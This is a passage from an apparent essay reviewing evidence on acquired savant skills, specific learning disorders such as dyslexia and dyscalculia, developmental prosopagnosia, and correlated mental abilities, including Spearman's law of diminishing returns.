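| Remember studied material without adding false memories | 14 | 36% fewer false memories |

The drawing result is the most famous and probably the weakest. The original report, *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003), describes "stylistic changes", which are not necessarily improvements. Four of the 11 volunteers changed their drawing style, but only two of those four were among the eight who also had placebo stimulation. Neither of those two changed style with the placebo. The two volunteers who improved at proofreading were also among the four.

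The guessing experiment is more convincing, because the answers were numbers and all the volunteers also had a placebo session. In each session they guessed before the stimulation, just after it and an hour later. If the pulses had no effect, a volunteer would have a 1/3 chance of doing best just after the real pulses and a 2/3 chance of not doing best just after the placebo, so the chance of both would be 2/9. Eight of the 12 volunteers showed this pattern. The chance of eight or more doing so would be about 0.0012, close to the 0.001 that Snyder gives.

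So luck is a poor explanation. But Snyder's volunteers only made better guesses, a much smaller achievement than that of the autistic twins who inspired him. The twins reportedly saw a box of matches fall and both said "111" at once, which was the exact number.

In a later experiment, Richard Chi and Snyder used a weak electric current to make the left side of the brain less active and the right side more active. They asked people to join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Treffert reports that 14 of 33 people solved the puzzle with the current on, compared with none of 29 who had a placebo. But the puzzle depends on a single idea, that the lines can go outside the square, and having that idea is not a savant skill.

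Snyder wrote in 2009 that his hypothesis was still unproven and that independent researchers needed to replicate the findings. One other group, Young, Ridding and Morrell (2004), had already tried in *Switching skills on by turning off part of the brain*. They tested memory, drawing, mathematics and calendar calculation, and found that savant-type skills improved in 5 of 17 people during stimulation. This partly supports the hypothesis, but most participants did not respond. When researchers give people several tests, a few are likely to improve on something by chance, so it is important to know how many would improve with a placebo.

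A more recent experiment had the opposite result. Okamoto, Seiyama and colleagues (2024), in *Role of the left posterior middle temporal gyrus in shape recognition*, applied slow pulses further back in the left temporal lobe while people drew designs they had just seen. The 16 people in the analysis drew the complex designs less accurately, though the difference was only just significant. Simple release would predict better copies, but the site was different from Snyder's, and the researchers recorded more activity next to it, so the pulses may not have suppressed the area.

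One part of the fifth step has firmer support. Jung and Lambon Ralph (2021), in *Enhancing vs. inhibiting semantic performance with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, note that several experiments have used magnetic pulses over the anterior temporal lobe to make healthy people worse at tasks involving meaning. This does not establish whether raw detail then becomes available to them.

### Release, practice, perception or selection

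Friedberg and colleagues looked for signs of release in brain scans. They found that in healthy people, a visual area at the back of the brain tends to be less active when the regions that the 17 artists had lost are more active. They suggest that losing those regions releases the visual area. But they found the same relationship for the regions lost by 45 of the 51 patients who had not taken up art, and a direct comparison of the two groups' maps showed no difference. If the disease releases the visual area, most patients still don't become artists. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that becoming one may also require latent talent or encouraging surroundings.

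One woman had scans 14 months apart, before and after she started painting. The visual area had become more active, as the release theory predicts. But painting itself might have caused the change, and the researchers had no repeated scans of similar patients for comparison.

Treffert thinks that damage to the left hemisphere often leads the right hemisphere to take on more work and release dormant abilities. Padgett doesn't fit this view well, because the extra brain activity that accompanied his images was only on the left. *Braque and Kokoschka* (Zaidel, 2017) describes two painters who suffered head wounds in the First World War, Georges Braque probably on the left and Oskar Kokoschka probably on the right. Both went on painting in the same style and just as well. The side of Braque's wound is a guess from the position of a bandage in a photograph, and an established painter may have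 few dormant abilities left to release. Still, the two cases count against the idea that artistic skill belongs to the right hemisphere.

New motivation is a simpler explanation for much of the art. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* (Didic, De Anna and colleagues, 2026) describes Patrick, a physiotherapist who developed the disease in his fifties. He collected shells and shiny scraps, sometimes from around dustbins, and stitched or glued them onto hats, shoes and clothes. The researchers compare his urge to a craving. His wife encouraged it, although some neighbours found it shameful.

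*Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease* describes other patients who stand at an easel for hours and compulsively repeat the same compositions. Someone who paints for three hours a day practises for nearly 3,300 hours in three years, far more than most healthy adults ever spend drawing. Shugart's *In FTD, Brain Atrophy Lifts Lid on Creative Circuits* reports that patients may keep making art for eight years or more.

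Friedberg and colleagues also found that, in the artists but not the other patients, the size of the visual area correlated with the size of the area controlling the right hand. Practice could have strengthened both areas, or the link could be a lifelong trait that made these people more likely to take up art.

Changed perception fits Padgett's case better than those of most of the painters. In *Serotonergic Hyperactivity as a Potential Factor in Developmental, Acquired and Drug-Induced Synesthesia*, Brogaard (2013) proposes that dying brain cells release chemicals that overexcite their neighbours, which sometimes causes lasting new connections to form. She suggests that few patients develop synaesthesia because brains differ in how readily they form new connections and the injury has to be in the right place. *A New Environmental Dependency Syndrome Occurring With Frontotemporal Lobe Degeneration*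 describes a patient who saw certain objects spread across his surroundings and drew these illusions with remarkable skill. A strange new experience gives someone a subject and a reason to draw it but doesn't explain the skill.

The last explanation is selective reporting. About 56 million people have a mild brain injury each year. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million discovers a striking talent each year for ordinary reasons. Then about 56 of the people injured each year would discover one within a year of their injury by coincidence. Over eight years that would be nearly 450 people, several times the 91 cases recorded by 2018.

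Brogaard told Live Science that it would be "quite a coincidence" if Padgett had had a special brain and then an injury as well. That is true of Padgett in particular, but so many people are injured that some are bound to have had unusual brains already, and those are the people journalists and scientists hear about. Selective reporting explains the dementia findings less well, because Friedberg and colleagues searched the records of a whole clinic and the semantic variant stood out.

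The explanations make different predictions about what people can do at the start and how they change:

| Explanation | First attempts after the injury | Later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Release from inhibition | Already far better than the person's earlier work | Improve little with practice |
| Motivation and practice | Ordinary for a beginner | Improve with hours spent, as they do for healthy learners |
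| Changed perception | Unusual subjects, ordinary technique | Subjects change if the unusual perception fades |
| Selective reporting | On average no better than those of uninjured people | No more likely to become exceptional than those of uninjured people |

The most useful observation would therefore be the quality of people's first drawings, before they have had time to practise. Researchers could give a drawing test to every patient newly diagnosed with semantic dementia, whether or not they cared about art, and repeat it each year while relatives recorded hours of practice. They would also need earlier drawings or a healthy comparison group, and judges who did not know which drawings were which. If 6.7% of patients became artists, researchers would need to test about 300 to find 20.

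### What "latent" could mean

People who say that everyone has latent savant skills may mean that a finished skill already exists in the brain and inhibition keeps it from showing. They may instead mean that everyone could learn the skill, but most people never do because they lack the interest, the time or some unusual experience that would get them started.

Good evidence that a skill can appear fully formed after an injury would be a person who performed well on a test soon after the injury, before any practice, and who demonstrably lacked the skill beforehand. Padgett, Serrell and the dementia patients don't meet this standard, and neither do some of Treffert's other well-known cases. Derek Amato, who had never touched a piano, reportedly took to it after a diving accident, but the evidence is anecdotal. After lightning struck Tony Cicoria, a surgeon, he first became obsessed with classical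 music and then wanted to play it.

The magnetic-stimulation experiments are the best evidence that these abilities draw on something already present, since fifteen minutes of pulses leave no time for practice. They suggest that healthy people have some information they normally use poorly, at least for estimating quantities. But besides visual information, drawing a realistic horse requires knowing which marks on paper will look like one, and nobody has shown that an untrained brain contains that knowledge.

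The evidence for a capacity to learn is much better. Hughes and colleagues taught ordinary adults to calculate weekdays, and Padgett seems to have had the capacity to learn when he began his college courses. This claim is more modest than Snyder's and allows for large differences in talent. An injury or disease may give someone the urge to draw all day, but the quality of the drawings could still depend on abilities the person already had.

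## Dyslexia, dyscalculia and how specific learning disorders are

Savants and patients like D.F. are rare, but most teachers have taught children with dyslexia or dyscalculia. Dyslexia is lasting trouble learning to read and spell, and dyscalculia is similar trouble with numbers and arithmetic. Both disorders begin in childhood, and they provide much more evidence than savants do on whether someone can grow up with one skill but without another that usually goes with it.

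### Diagnosis and the IQ gap

No brain scan can identify dyslexia. Clinicians compare a child's test scores with those of other children and decide how low is too low. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, has treated dyslexia and dyscalculia since 2013 as forms of one "specific learning disorder". Tannock (2014), in *DSM-5 Changes in Diagnostic Criteria for Specific Learning Disabilities (SLD)*, lists its four criteria:

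1. The child has had at least one of six listed difficulties for six months or more, despite extra help.
2. The child's scores are well below those expected for their age, and the difficulty interferes with school, work or daily life.
3. The problem began during the school years, even if it became obvious only later.
4. Nothing else explains it, such as intellectual disability, poor eyesight or bad teaching.

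A score in the lowest 16% might indicate a disorder, and one in the lowest 7% fits the diagnosis best. Tannock, who helped to revise the manual, calls any such cut-off somewhat arbitrary, because reading ability varies continuously.

The list leaves out IQ, which was central to the diagnosis for decades. In 1968 the World Federation of Neurology defined dyslexia as a failure to read and write as well as expected from one's intellectual abilities. Schools turned this into a rule about the gap between reading scores and IQ. In the version Siegel, Hurford and colleagues describe, a child's reading score had to be at least one standard deviation (15 points on the usual scale) below their IQ.

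The rule has a statistical flaw. If IQ and reading scores correlate at 0.5, children with an IQ of 130 will average 115 in reading. About half of them will have a gap of 15 points or more between the two scores, and most of that half will read better than the average child. Children with an IQ of 85 will average 92.5 in reading, and only about 4% of them will have a gap that large. The rule picks out many bright children who read adequately and misses many children with lower IQs who can barely read.

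Schools could fix this by comparing each child with others of the same IQ. But in 1994 Keith Stanovich and Linda Siegel made a more basic objection, that poor readers have the same underlying trouble with the sounds of words whether or not their IQ is higher than their reading score. Tannock adds that children with lower IQs respond about as well to extra teaching. *Developmental Trajectories for Children With Dyslexia and Low IQ Poor Readers* provides some contrary evidence. Awareness of sounds developed atypically in the dyslexic children but was only delayed in the low-IQ group, while the reverse was true of verbal short-term memory and naming speed. The two groups might therefore benefit from somewhat different teaching, although both had trouble with sounds.

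The International Dyslexia Association's *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) removed the phrase "often unexpected in relation to other cognitive abilities", the last reference in its definition to a gap between reading and other abilities. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, still requires reading to be below what a person's intellectual ability would predict. Schwartz (2025), in *What a New Dyslexia Definition Could Mean for Schools*, reports that 40 American states still let schools use this gap as a criterion in 2019–20, although federal law forbids states to require it. Bennett Shaywitz of Yale told her that without it schools will overlook gifted children who read just well enough to pass a cut-off but far worse than they could with help. Carroll, Holden and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a consensus on dyslexia*, put the question to a panel of 58 researchers, teachers,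 psychologists and people with dyslexia. They concluded that a gap is a possible sign of dyslexia but is neither necessary nor sufficient for the diagnosis.

The old rule also made it hard to learn how specific dyslexia is. If schools diagnose only children who read worse than their IQ predicts, every diagnosed child has a dissociation by definition, so counting them can't show how often poor reading occurs alone.

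### Separate weaknesses in reading and arithmetic

The best-known comparison of the two disorders is *Dyslexia and dyscalculia* (Landerl, Fussenegger and colleagues, 2009). The study tested 109 children aged eight to ten, of whom 21 had only dyslexia, 20 had only dyscalculia, 26 had both and 42 had neither. The tests covered awareness of speech sounds, short-term and working memory, naming speed, and simple judgements about quantities shown as numerals or as sets of objects.

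| Group | Trouble with speech sounds | Trouble with quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Dyslexia only (21) | yes | no |
| Dyscalculia only (20) | no | yes |
| Both (26) | yes | yes |

This is a double dissociation between groups of children. The children with both disorders had, in effect, the two sets of problems added together, which suggests that they did not have a separate third disorder.

Other results from this research group show the same pattern. *Developmental dyscalculia and basic numerical capacities* (Landerl, Bevan and Butterworth, 2004) found that children with only dyscalculia did badly on basic number tasks even though their IQ, vocabulary and working memory were on the high side of average, so low general ability did not explain their poor arithmetic. *Naming speed in dyslexia and dyscalculia* (Willburger, Fussenegger and colleagues) found that dyslexic children were slow at naming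 things in general, while dyscalculic children were slow only at naming quantities.

However, these are group averages, and Caramazza's warning about averaging patients applies to children too. *Distinct neural signatures of cognitive subtypes of dyslexia* describes German children who had dyslexia but no measurable trouble with speech sounds, possibly because German spelling is so regular. Carroll's panel agreed that trouble with sounds is the most common weakness in dyslexia but does not fully explain it. Landerl and colleagues chose children to fill four groups, so their group sizes don't show how often the disorders occur separately.

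### How often the disorders occur together

For that, researchers have to test whole schools. Loredo, Luque and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of risk for dyslexia, risk for dyscalculia, and their comorbidity*, gave short computerised tests to 691 Spanish pupils in the last two years of primary school. They classed 59 as at risk of dyslexia and 29 as at risk of dyscalculia, with 14 children in both groups. If the two risks were unrelated, we would expect 59 × 29 / 691, or about 2.5 children, to have both. The numbers in brackets are the ones expected by chance:

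| | At risk in mathematics | Not at risk in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| At risk in reading | 14 (2.5) | 45 (56.5) |
| Not at risk in reading | 15 (26.5) | 617 (605.5) |

The overlap is more than five times what chance would produce. Only 14 children had both risks, but even the low end of the researchers' uncertainty range, 1.1% of pupils, is three times the chance figure. Still, 60 of the 74 children with either risk had only one.

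Loredo and colleagues report that 48% of the children at risk in mathematics were also at risk in reading, while 24% of those at risk in reading were also at risk in mathematics. They suggest that mathematics depends on language more than reading depends on number. The percentages alone don't support this, because the same 14 children were at risk in both, and 14 is a larger share of the 29 at risk in mathematics than of the 59 at risk in reading.

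A much larger Dutch study, *Co-Occurrence and Causality Among ADHD, Dyslexia, and Dyscalculia* (van Bergen, de Zeeuw and colleagues, 2025), gives a more reliable estimate. It used records on up to 19,125 twins and 2,150 of their siblings. Children with any one of the three conditions were 2.1 to 3.1 times as likely as other children to have a second. Even so, 77.3% of those with a condition had just one.

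The amount of overlap depends a good deal on the cut-off. Loredo and colleagues list an Austrian study of 2,586 children in which well over a third of those with one difficulty also had the other when the cut-off was one standard deviation below average. The share fell to about a quarter when the cut-off was one and a half standard deviations below average.

None of this requires a special link between the disorders. *The Association Between Arithmetic and Reading Performance in School* (Singer and Strasser, 2024) combined 68 samples with 58,923 pupils and found an average correlation of 0.55 between reading and arithmetic. If both skills follow the bell curve and the lowest 7% in each counts as a disorder, this correlation implies that about 31% of children with one disorder will have the other, more than four times the rate expected by chance. *Specificity, Co-Occurrence, and Growth* puts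 the actual figure for poor readers at 30–50%. The overlap may therefore be little more than the positive manifold among the weakest pupils.

### How separable disorders can overlap

Frequent overlap might seem to contradict Landerl and colleagues' results, but a simple example shows that it doesn't. Imagine that dyslexia comes only from trouble with speech sounds and dyscalculia only from trouble with quantities. Of 1,000 children, 100 have early language difficulties, which give each of them a 40% chance of dyslexia and, independently, a 40% chance of dyscalculia. For each of the other 900 children, both chances are 1 in 30. In the table, the first number in each sum is the children with early language difficulties:

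| | Dyscalculia | No dyscalculia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexia | 16 + 1 = 17 | 24 + 29 = 53 | 70 |
| No dyslexia | 24 + 29 = 53 | 36 + 841 = 877 | 930 |

If 70 of 1,000 children have dyslexia and 70 have dyscalculia, we would expect 4.9 children to have both by chance (70 × 70 / 1,000). There are 17, about three and a half times as many. Yet neither disorder causes the other and each has its own mechanism, so curing a child's dyslexia would not improve their arithmetic.

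The percentages in the example are invented. I chose early language difficulties because Snowling, Moll and Hulme (2021) link them to both disorders in *Language difficulties are a shared risk factor*.

### Generalist genes

Twin studies also point to a shared genetic cause. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and non-identical twins about half. If one twin's reading predicts the other twin's mathematics better in identical pairs than in non-identical ones, some of the same genes probably affect both skills. Researchers use such comparisons to calculate a genetic correlation, which is 1 if the genetic influences on the two skills coincide completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

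Plomin, Kovas and Haworth (2007), in *Generalist Genes*, argued that largely the same genes affect reading, mathematics and other school skills. *Reading and Generalist Genes* gives an average genetic correlation of about 0.70 between reading and mathematics, though *Learning Abilities and Disabilities* reports that individual studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.98. Most of this early work covered the whole range of ability, and the researchers predicted similar results for disorders because they saw disorders as simply the low end of that range. The prediction has held up well. *Insights into Dyslexia Genetics Research from the Last Two Decades* cites a meta-analysis of 38 twin studies that put the genetic correlation between dyslexia and dyscalculia at 0.71.

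Genes could account for most of the ordinary correlation between the two skills. In *Shared genes explain why ADHD, dyslexia, and dyscalculia often occur together* (Dolan, 2025), Elsje van Bergen says that about 75% of the differences among children in learning to read, spell and do mathematics are genetic. If that figure applies to both skills and their genetic correlation is 0.70, shared genes alone would produce a correlation of 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.53, close to the 0.55 that Singer and Strasser found. The estimates come from different children and tests, so the close match is partly luck.

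Van Bergen and colleagues also tested the alternative explanation that one difficulty causes another. If poor reading held back mathematics, children's reading at seven should help predict their mathematics at ten, even after controlling for their earlier mathematical ability. They found such an effect only from reading to spelling. Carroll's panel, however, agreed that dyslexia can affect how children learn mathematics. Both could be right, since an effect limited to severely dyslexic children might barely show up in a whole population.

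Generalist genes do not imply a single ability. A genetic correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the genetic variation in each skill independent of the other (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Even a much higher correlation would not show that two skills share a mechanism. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* reported a genetic correlation of 0.88 between reading real words and reading invented ones, yet these two skills dissociated in KT and WB after brain injury. The same genes may influence the growth of many parts of the brain, but an injury can damage just one part.

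### The multiple-deficit model

In 2006 the psychologist Bruce Pennington proposed a model that allows for both the separate weaknesses and the overlap. On his account, many genetic and environmental risks each make several mental skills a little weaker, and a child develops dyslexia when enough of the weaknesses that matter for reading add up. No single weakness is necessary or sufficient for a disorder. Some weaknesses, such as trouble with speech sounds, matter mainly for one disorder, but the disorders often occur together because other weaknesses contribute to several of them. Moll, Goebel and Snowling (2015) discuss slow processing and poor working memory as possible shared weaknesses.

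Most specialists now broadly accept that dyslexia has more than one cause. Carroll's panel rejected single-cause explanations, and the International Dyslexia Association's new definition refers to combinations of genetic, neurobiological and environmental influences.

A model with so many possible causes can fit almost any child, so it is useful only if it makes predictions that could fail. *Cognitive profiles of children with isolated and comorbid learning difficulties* describes one. Suppose that children with dyslexia alone and children with dyscalculia alone are each 6 points slower than average on some test. If the slowness has unrelated causes in the two disorders, children with both should be about 12 points slower. If the same slowness contributes to both disorders, they should be less than 12 points slower, because adding the two deficits counts the shared part twice. Trouble with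 speech sounds is specific to dyslexia and trouble with quantities is specific to dyscalculia, so these deficits should add up in children with both disorders, as Landerl and colleagues found.

### The developmental objection

Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Michael Thomas objected to treating developmental disorders as if they were brain injuries. An injury in adulthood damages a system that has already developed. When a child's brain differs from the start, the difference affects everything the child learns, and other parts of the brain develop differently as a result. In a 2002 paper they called the assumption that the rest of the system is normal "residual normality", and argued that researchers had rarely checked it. They also showed with artificial neural networks that altering a network before training can have quite different effects from damaging it afterwards.

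Their main example was Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. People who have it are usually poor at spatial tasks but much better at language, and many score in the normal range for recognising faces. Experiments suggested that they recognise faces in an unusual way, relying more on individual features and less on how the features are arranged, so a normal score may not mean that the syndrome has spared a module for faces.

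Karmiloff-Smith also worked with Sarah Paterson on a 1999 comparison of Williams syndrome with Down syndrome. Adults with Williams syndrome had larger vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome but were worse with numbers. Among toddlers, however, the two groups understood about equally few words, and those with Williams syndrome were better at noticing a change in the number of objects. Inferring the early weaknesses from the adults' results would therefore have been a mistake.

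The objection challenges Coltheart's assumption that damage adds nothing new to the system. That assumption is doubtful even for adults who relearn a skill after an injury, and much more doubtful for a child who has had years to adapt. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, concludes that behaviour alone can misleadingly suggest modules, and that researchers also need evidence from the brain.

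One reply is that residual normality is an empirical claim, which may be false for Williams syndrome but roughly true for a milder or narrower condition. Researchers can test it by checking both whether people score normally on the spared tasks and whether they do them in the ordinary way. Caramazza's more general answer to critics of the method's assumptions was that the method should be judged by whether it has improved our understanding of the mind. This is reasonable, but McGeer points out that the two sides disagree about what counts as an improvement. A theory that predicts patients' scores might still describe mechanisms that no brain contains.

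Even if the objection is right, a child who learns arithmetic normally but can't learn to read fluently shows that a person can acquire the first skill without the second, however unusual the child's brain may be. Karmiloff-Smith and Thomas argue against the further conclusion that ordinary children have a separate module for each skill.

### A lifelong failure to recognise faces

Developmental prosopagnosia may be a narrower disorder than dyslexia or dyscalculia. People with it have always had trouble recognising faces, sometimes even those of close relatives, despite normal eyesight and no known brain injury. Many rely on voices, hair or clothes instead.

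A man known as Edward, one of the most thoroughly tested cases, has trouble recognising faces. In a 2004 study, Brad Duchaine and his colleagues tested whether his trouble was specific to faces or involved some broader skill, such as telling apart similar members of any category. They trained him to recognise greebles, invented objects that differ from one another in small ways, much as faces do. He learned them as well as healthy people did. If he were generally unable to become an expert at recognising similar things, he would have failed at greebles too.

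Edward's case is good evidence that someone can grow up with normal object recognition and very poor face recognition. It is weaker evidence for an inborn face module, because a small early difference, such as paying less attention to faces as a baby, could have had large effects by adulthood.

He may also be unusual among people with the condition. In 2018 Joseph Geskin and Marlene Behrmann reviewed the published cases and found 238 that gave enough information to judge. About 80% of these people had some trouble recognising objects as well as faces. Other researchers, including Duchaine, replied that the proportion depends on how poor object recognition has to be to count as impaired. Someone who is slightly below average at recognising cars but can't recognise their own mother still has a very uneven profile. By the statistical criteria for single patients, that could be a strong dissociation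 rather than a classical one.

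## Correlated abilities in the general population and at high intelligence

Healthy people also have uneven abilities, and we can estimate roughly how uneven from the correlations between mental tests. Suppose that many people take ten tests scored on the same scale, with a variance of 1, and that any two of the tests correlate at *r*. We can then treat each score as the sum of a part shared by all ten of the person's scores, with variance *r*, and a part specific to that test, with variance 1 − *r*. Only the specific part makes someone better at one test than another, so a person's scores should vary around their own average with a variance of 1 − *r*.

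The tests in many batteries have an average correlation of about 0.4 with one another. One person's scores therefore vary around their own average with a standard deviation of about √0.6, or 0.77, compared with 1 for the whole population on a single test. The highest and lowest of ten random values from a bell curve are 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, so a person's best and worst scores on ten tests should differ by about 3.08 × 0.77, or 2.4 population standard deviations. Someone who is exactly average overall will typically be at about the 88th percentile on their best test and the 12th on their worst.

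The Wechsler tests, the most widely used IQ tests, score each subtest on a scale with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so the predicted gap is about 7 points. In 1976 the psychologist Alan Kaufman found that the average gap between a child's best and worst of ten subtests was also 7 points among the 2,200 American children whose scores had set the norms for one of these tests, the WISC-R. An examiner who treated a gap that large as a sign of a disorder would see a disorder in roughly half of all children.

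Some of the gap is measurement error, because subtests are short and children have lapses, so longer tests are a better guide. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) analysed seven broad abilities, including reasoning, short-term memory and processing speed, in 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101. Its results for schoolchildren imply an average correlation of about 0.46 between abilities, which leaves a variance of 0.54 within each child. The measures had an average reliability of about 0.9, so error accounts for only about 0.1 of that 0.54, and roughly four-fifths of the unevenness was real.

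### Why the tests correlate

Psychologists have four main explanations of the positive manifold. The oldest is Spearman's theory that all tests draw on one general ability. Vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, so modern versions add verbal, spatial and other group abilities between the general one and the tests. Kovacs and Conway (2019) object that nobody has established what the general ability is in the mind or the brain.

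In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they use some of the same small elements. His model is easy to work through:

1. A mind has 1,000 elements. Each is stronger in some people than in others, and the strengths are all independent.
2. Test A uses 400 elements picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths. Test B uses its own random 400.
3. About 40% of A's elements will also be in B's set, so the tests share 160.
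4. The correlation is the shared number divided by the number each test uses, 160/400, or 0.4.

If every test uses a random 40% of a mind's elements, all the tests will correlate at about 0.4 and a general factor will appear, even though the mind has no general ability.

Tests A and B can still dissociate. An injury that destroys the 240 elements used only by A removes 60% of the elements A uses and does not affect B. Another patient could lose the 240 used only by B. Together, the two patients would show a double dissociation even though neither test has its own module.

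Patients who fail only one test out of many are harder to explain with this model. A third test, C, would use about 96 (40%) of the 240 elements that the first patient lost, so that patient would also lose nearly a quarter of C's 400 elements. In a battery of ten tests, only about four of A's elements would belong to no other test (400 × 0.6⁹). Almost any injury that badly impaired performance on A would therefore lower scores on the other tests too. To explain a narrow deficit, Thomson's followers have to assume that tests do not draw on elements at random, and that the elements for similar tests lie close together in the brain.

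In 2006, Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out separate but strengthen one another as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what she reads, and reading teaches her more words. If this continues throughout childhood, correlations should rise with age. Tucker-Drob found significant increases of this kind among schoolchildren in two of the seven abilities he studied. However, *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review, found only negligible increases among adolescents and no support for a decrease.

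Kovacs and Conway's own explanation is process overlap theory, which holds that most tests require executive processes, such as staying focused and ignoring distractions, as well as skills specific to words, shapes or numbers. They base this partly on memory research. In a word-span test, people memorise a list of words. In a reading-span test, they read sentences and remember the last word of each, so they have to remember words while doing another task. Tests of the second type predict intelligence better, and their verbal and spatial versions correlate more strongly with each other than those of the first type.

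On this theory, *g* is a result of the correlations, not their cause. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises a person's income, education and social position but does not cause any of them. They report a simulation in which no process was shared by all the tests, yet a standard model with a strong general factor fitted the scores well. As with the cars described earlier, finding a general factor doesn't show which explanation is right, and the same would be true of finding one across language models.

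### What brain damage adds

Brain injuries provide a more direct test, because the explanations imply different effects when one part of the system fails. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, conclude from the published evidence that damage to a small area of the cortex impairs only particular abilities. They think this best fits either a bifactor model, in which each test depends separately on *g* and on narrower abilities, or a version of Thomson's model.

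Mutualism is mainly a theory about how abilities help one another grow. Reading may have built up someone's vocabulary in childhood, and the words need not disappear if a stroke at sixty stops that person from reading. Some count the lesion evidence against mutualism, since the failure of one ability should weaken the others it supports. But this is a serious problem only for a version in which adult abilities still depend on one another from day to day.

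Other researchers have compared many patients' brain scans to find where damage lowers *g* itself. For each point in the brain, they test whether people with damage there score lower. *Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* studied 402 patients and found the strongest link deep in the left hemisphere, where several bundles of nerve fibres meet near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. In this sample, *g* was statistically indistinguishable from working memory. When the researchers used their map to predict *g* in 101 new stroke patients, the predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.42, accounting for about 18% of the variation in scores.

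Studies disagree about where brain damage impairs fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, linked its loss to limited areas of the frontal and parietal lobes. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* describes another large study, which linked it to the very front of the left frontal lobe. The studies may disagree partly because researchers have used different tests, some of which do not measure fluid intelligence well.

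Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, asked whether *g* also distorts maps of narrower abilities. Using scores from 473 patients on up to 23 tests, they mapped language, memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability twice, with and without the variance that all the tests shared. The maps of the separate abilities resembled one another significantly less once the shared variance was removed. Some of this change is unsurprising, because the second set of maps came from a model that made the abilities statistically independent. Still, the result suggests that researchers who map language from a single test may mistake damage that lowers performance on everything for damage to language.

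Like the earlier study, this one linked *g* mainly to the left hemisphere. About half of the 23 tests involve understanding or producing words, which for most people depends on that hemisphere, so a battery with more spatial tests might have given a different map. Even if studies reliably found the same location for *g*, this would not prove that there is a single general ability. Coltheart pointed out that symptoms can occur together because one injury has damaged several unrelated components. In a mind like the one Thomson described, an injury where many nerve fibres cross could lower scores on many tests.

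### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman suspected that *r*, treated so far as the same for everyone, varies with ability. In 1927 he reported that twelve tests correlated at 0.466 on average among 78 normal children, but at 0.782 among 22 children whom he called "defective". His hypothesis, now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns, is that mental tests correlate less strongly among people of higher ability. He compared *g* to an engine's fuel. More fuel helps an engine that is short of it, but after a certain point extra fuel makes little difference and the engine's design matters more.

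Process overlap theory offers a similar reason. Suppose that solving a puzzle takes both concentration and spatial skill, and that the chance of success is the product of the two. For someone whose concentration is 0.5, raising spatial skill from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.45. For someone whose concentration is 0.95, the same improvement raises it from 0.67 to 0.86, almost twice as much. Poor concentration therefore reduces the effect of people's particular strengths, which makes their scores on different tests more alike.

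The law attracted little attention until Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived it in 1989. They divided the norm samples of two Wechsler tests into five groups by ability. According to Tucker-Drob, the average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 in the lowest group, with IQs below 78, to about 0.4 in the highest, with IQs above 122. *Differences in Heritability Across Groups Differing in Ability* (Detterman, Thompson and Plomin, 1990) reported a similar decline in 140 pairs of twins, except in the lowest group, which was very small.

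In 1996, Ian Deary and his colleagues found a much smaller effect in over 10,000 Irish schoolchildren. They split the children into high and low scorers on one test and calculated how much of the variance in seven other tests a single component explained. When the dividing test was verbal reasoning, the component explained 43.6% of the variance for low scorers and 36.2% for high scorers, according to Sorjonen and Melin's *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*. With seven tests, this corresponds to average correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26. Tucker-Drob puts the study's overall difference at only about 2 percentage points, perhaps because he summarised a different comparison from the same paper.

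Tucker-Drob modelled each ability as a curve, *a* + *bg* + *cg*², after allowing for age, instead of splitting people into groups. If *c* is negative, the ability rises less with each increase in *g*. All his estimates of *c* were negative, though only 11 of the 21 were statistically significant. For adults' verbal knowledge, *b* was 25.4 and *c* was −7.8. The slope of the curve is *b* + 2*cg*, so it was 41 points for people one standard deviation below average in *g* and about 10 for people one standard deviation above. For long-term memory retrieval, the slope only fell from 7.0 to 5.6.

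Across all seven abilities, *g* explained 20 to 45 percentage points less of the variance at the 93rd percentile than at the 7th. The figures for the top of the range need some caution, because a curve of this kind has to turn downwards eventually. The curve for adults' verbal knowledge does so at about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Taken literally, this would mean that beyond that point, brighter people know less.

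Most reviewers have supported the law. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies published over a century and found that correlations between abilities fall as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* covers 51 studies judged methodologically sound, with 264,300 participants, and reaches the same conclusion for children and adults. But Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, point out that only a little over half of the studies in Blum and Holling's analysis directly confirmed the law.

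Moritz Breit of the University of Trier has studied whether the effect depends on age. In Breit, Brunner and Preckel (2020), *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence*, the effect was stronger among older adolescents in one large sample, but there was little sign of it in another. In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), his team analysed German norms for the Wechsler tests from 4,129 people and found the effect at all ages. Petrova (2026), in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower*, reports that it was fairly stable in childhood, grew sharply from the middle teens to the late twenties, and then weakened. Other researchers have found no effect in Wechsler norms from the United States, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, so results can be inconsistent even with a well-known test.

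### How the effect can arise by accident

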